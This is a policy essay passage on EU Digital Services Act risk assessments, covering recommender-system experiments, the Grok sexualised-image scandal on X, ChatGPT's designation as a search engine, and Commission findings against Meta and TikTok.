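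The effects of recommender systems on society are hard to measure, partly because almost everyone is exposed to them. Researchers can find people who don't use X, but these people differ from users in age, interests and politics, and most use another service with a similar feed. Comparing a country with itself ten years earlier does not help much either, because many other things changed over the same period. If trust in politicians falls, the cause might be recommender systems, a recession, a scandal or television news, and these also affect one another.

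Effects also spread from users to non-users. Suppose a feed has raised hostility towards political opponents by 4 points on a 100-point scale among its users, and by 3 points among non-users, who hear the same quarrels from relatives and on the news. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 1 point, which misses three quarters of the effect on users and all of the effect on non-users.

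Slow change is easy to miss as well. Say hostility rises by half a point a year, individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a pollster questions 1,000 different people each year. The margin of error for the change between two polls is:

1.96 × √(2 × 25²/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

The rise would take more than four years to exceed the margin. By then the company would have changed its algorithm many times, and nobody could say which version was responsible.

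Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm. One reader may see an angry post about a government as polarisation, while another sees it as legitimate protest. Even though screen time is easy to measure, TikTok argues that scientists do not agree on its effects. According to RTÉ, it quotes a 2025 UNICEF study that found "no clear evidence" that screen time directly harms children's mental health. The quoted finding does not cover the more specific worry about what children see during that time.

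### Two experiments on feeds

Like the chatbot trials, randomised experiments on feeds deal with some of these problems. Meta worked with outside academics on the largest of them, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. Some users kept the usual feed, while others got one that showed the newest posts first.

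People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The feed did not detectably change their polarisation, political knowledge or reported political participation.

This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little average effect on that person's politics, but weaker evidence that feeds have little effect on society. The participants' friends, and the politicians and news outlets they followed, kept posting for an audience that mostly had the usual algorithm. The change also altered several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the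 normal one.

Piccardi and colleagues tried a narrower change on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in November 2025. For ten days, 1,256 people used a browser extension that changed the order of their feeds. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in such feelings across the US population.

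The two results are compatible because one study replaced the whole ranking method, while the other isolated the kind of post most likely to cause hostility. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect would fade, persist or grow. Multiplying 2 points by the number of users would also not give the effect on a country.

The second study's method may matter more for regulation than its result. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, so another team could repeat the experiment. A platform could also measure effects on non-users by changing the feed for everyone in some randomly chosen towns and surveying both users and non-users there. Running such an experiment near an election would raise obvious objections, and Article 34 does not require it.

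### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok, the service's built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs, including children. The harm in this case was not hard to define or count. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images.

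None of X's first three yearly reports assessed Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls well managed. The 2025 report warned that generative AI made illegal images more likely, but it treated them as something users might bring to X. According to Scott and Jahangir, the 2026 report still refers mostly to images made elsewhere.

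Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". This seems right, since users could summon the chatbot within X and its images appeared there. The assessment would mean little if companies could choose which features to leave out.

The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it submitted a separate assessment before adding Grok's functions. The second question is especially important because the 2025 report covered a period that ended in June, months before the scandal. A yearly report could not have caught the problem in time, but an assessment before launch might have. SCL's *European Commission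 investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's plan to let Grok run its recommender system.

More than ten months later, the Commission had still not reached a decision. Two US attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies over the images on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The EU's new ban on AI tools that create such images took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced this one.

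### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company will have to assess risks, including those to elections, minors and mental wellbeing, and pay for audits.

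The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most conversations with ChatGPT may not involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the law's strictest duties cover those that don't. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, the same argument Vergnolle makes about Grok. They also note a precedent against this, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

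If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could write a thorough report on how ChatGPT picks and cites news sources without examining the long private conversations in which people discuss suicide. If they also cover chat, vetted researchers could request OpenAI's unpublished data on how well it identifies users in distress. Vetted researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, are already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

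### Paperwork, or a record that regulators can test

ECNL asks whether the assessments are just "tick-box exercises". The regulators' yearly overview has not helped much, since *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the overview's first edition as largely a descriptive compilation. A company can write a hundred pages of policies and ratings without making any claim that anyone could prove wrong.

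Defenders reply that the reports become useful through repetition. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that because the Commission must respect free expression, it should run a procedure rather than define acceptable risk itself. In this "virtuous loop", civil society criticises each round of reports and gradually refines the standards. Concern for free expression is a serious reason for caution about speech, but it is much less persuasive for child abuse images or fraud, where the law already forbids the content.

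Recent enforcement provides the best evidence for the defenders. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Part of its case, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), is that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports. Without those reports, the Commission would have found it harder to show that Meta had known about the problem and failed to learn from it. X, by contrast, cites unchanged scores for illegal content in its 2025 report as evidence that the risks "continue to be managed".

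The Commission used the same approach against TikTok. In November it preliminarily found that the company had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It had made a similar finding about addictive design in February, and TikTok called that finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

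These findings are not final, and those against Meta came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its case. But they show that a poor assessment can become evidence against the company that wrote it. The record would be far more useful if companies had to include figures they already collect, such as how many people use each safety tool and how often users see each kind of harmful content.

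Even then, the Commission would need a way to decide when a risk is low enough. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers, make scams easier to report, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. These steps are sensible, but the announcement gives no acceptable rate for the scam advertisements that remain afterwards.
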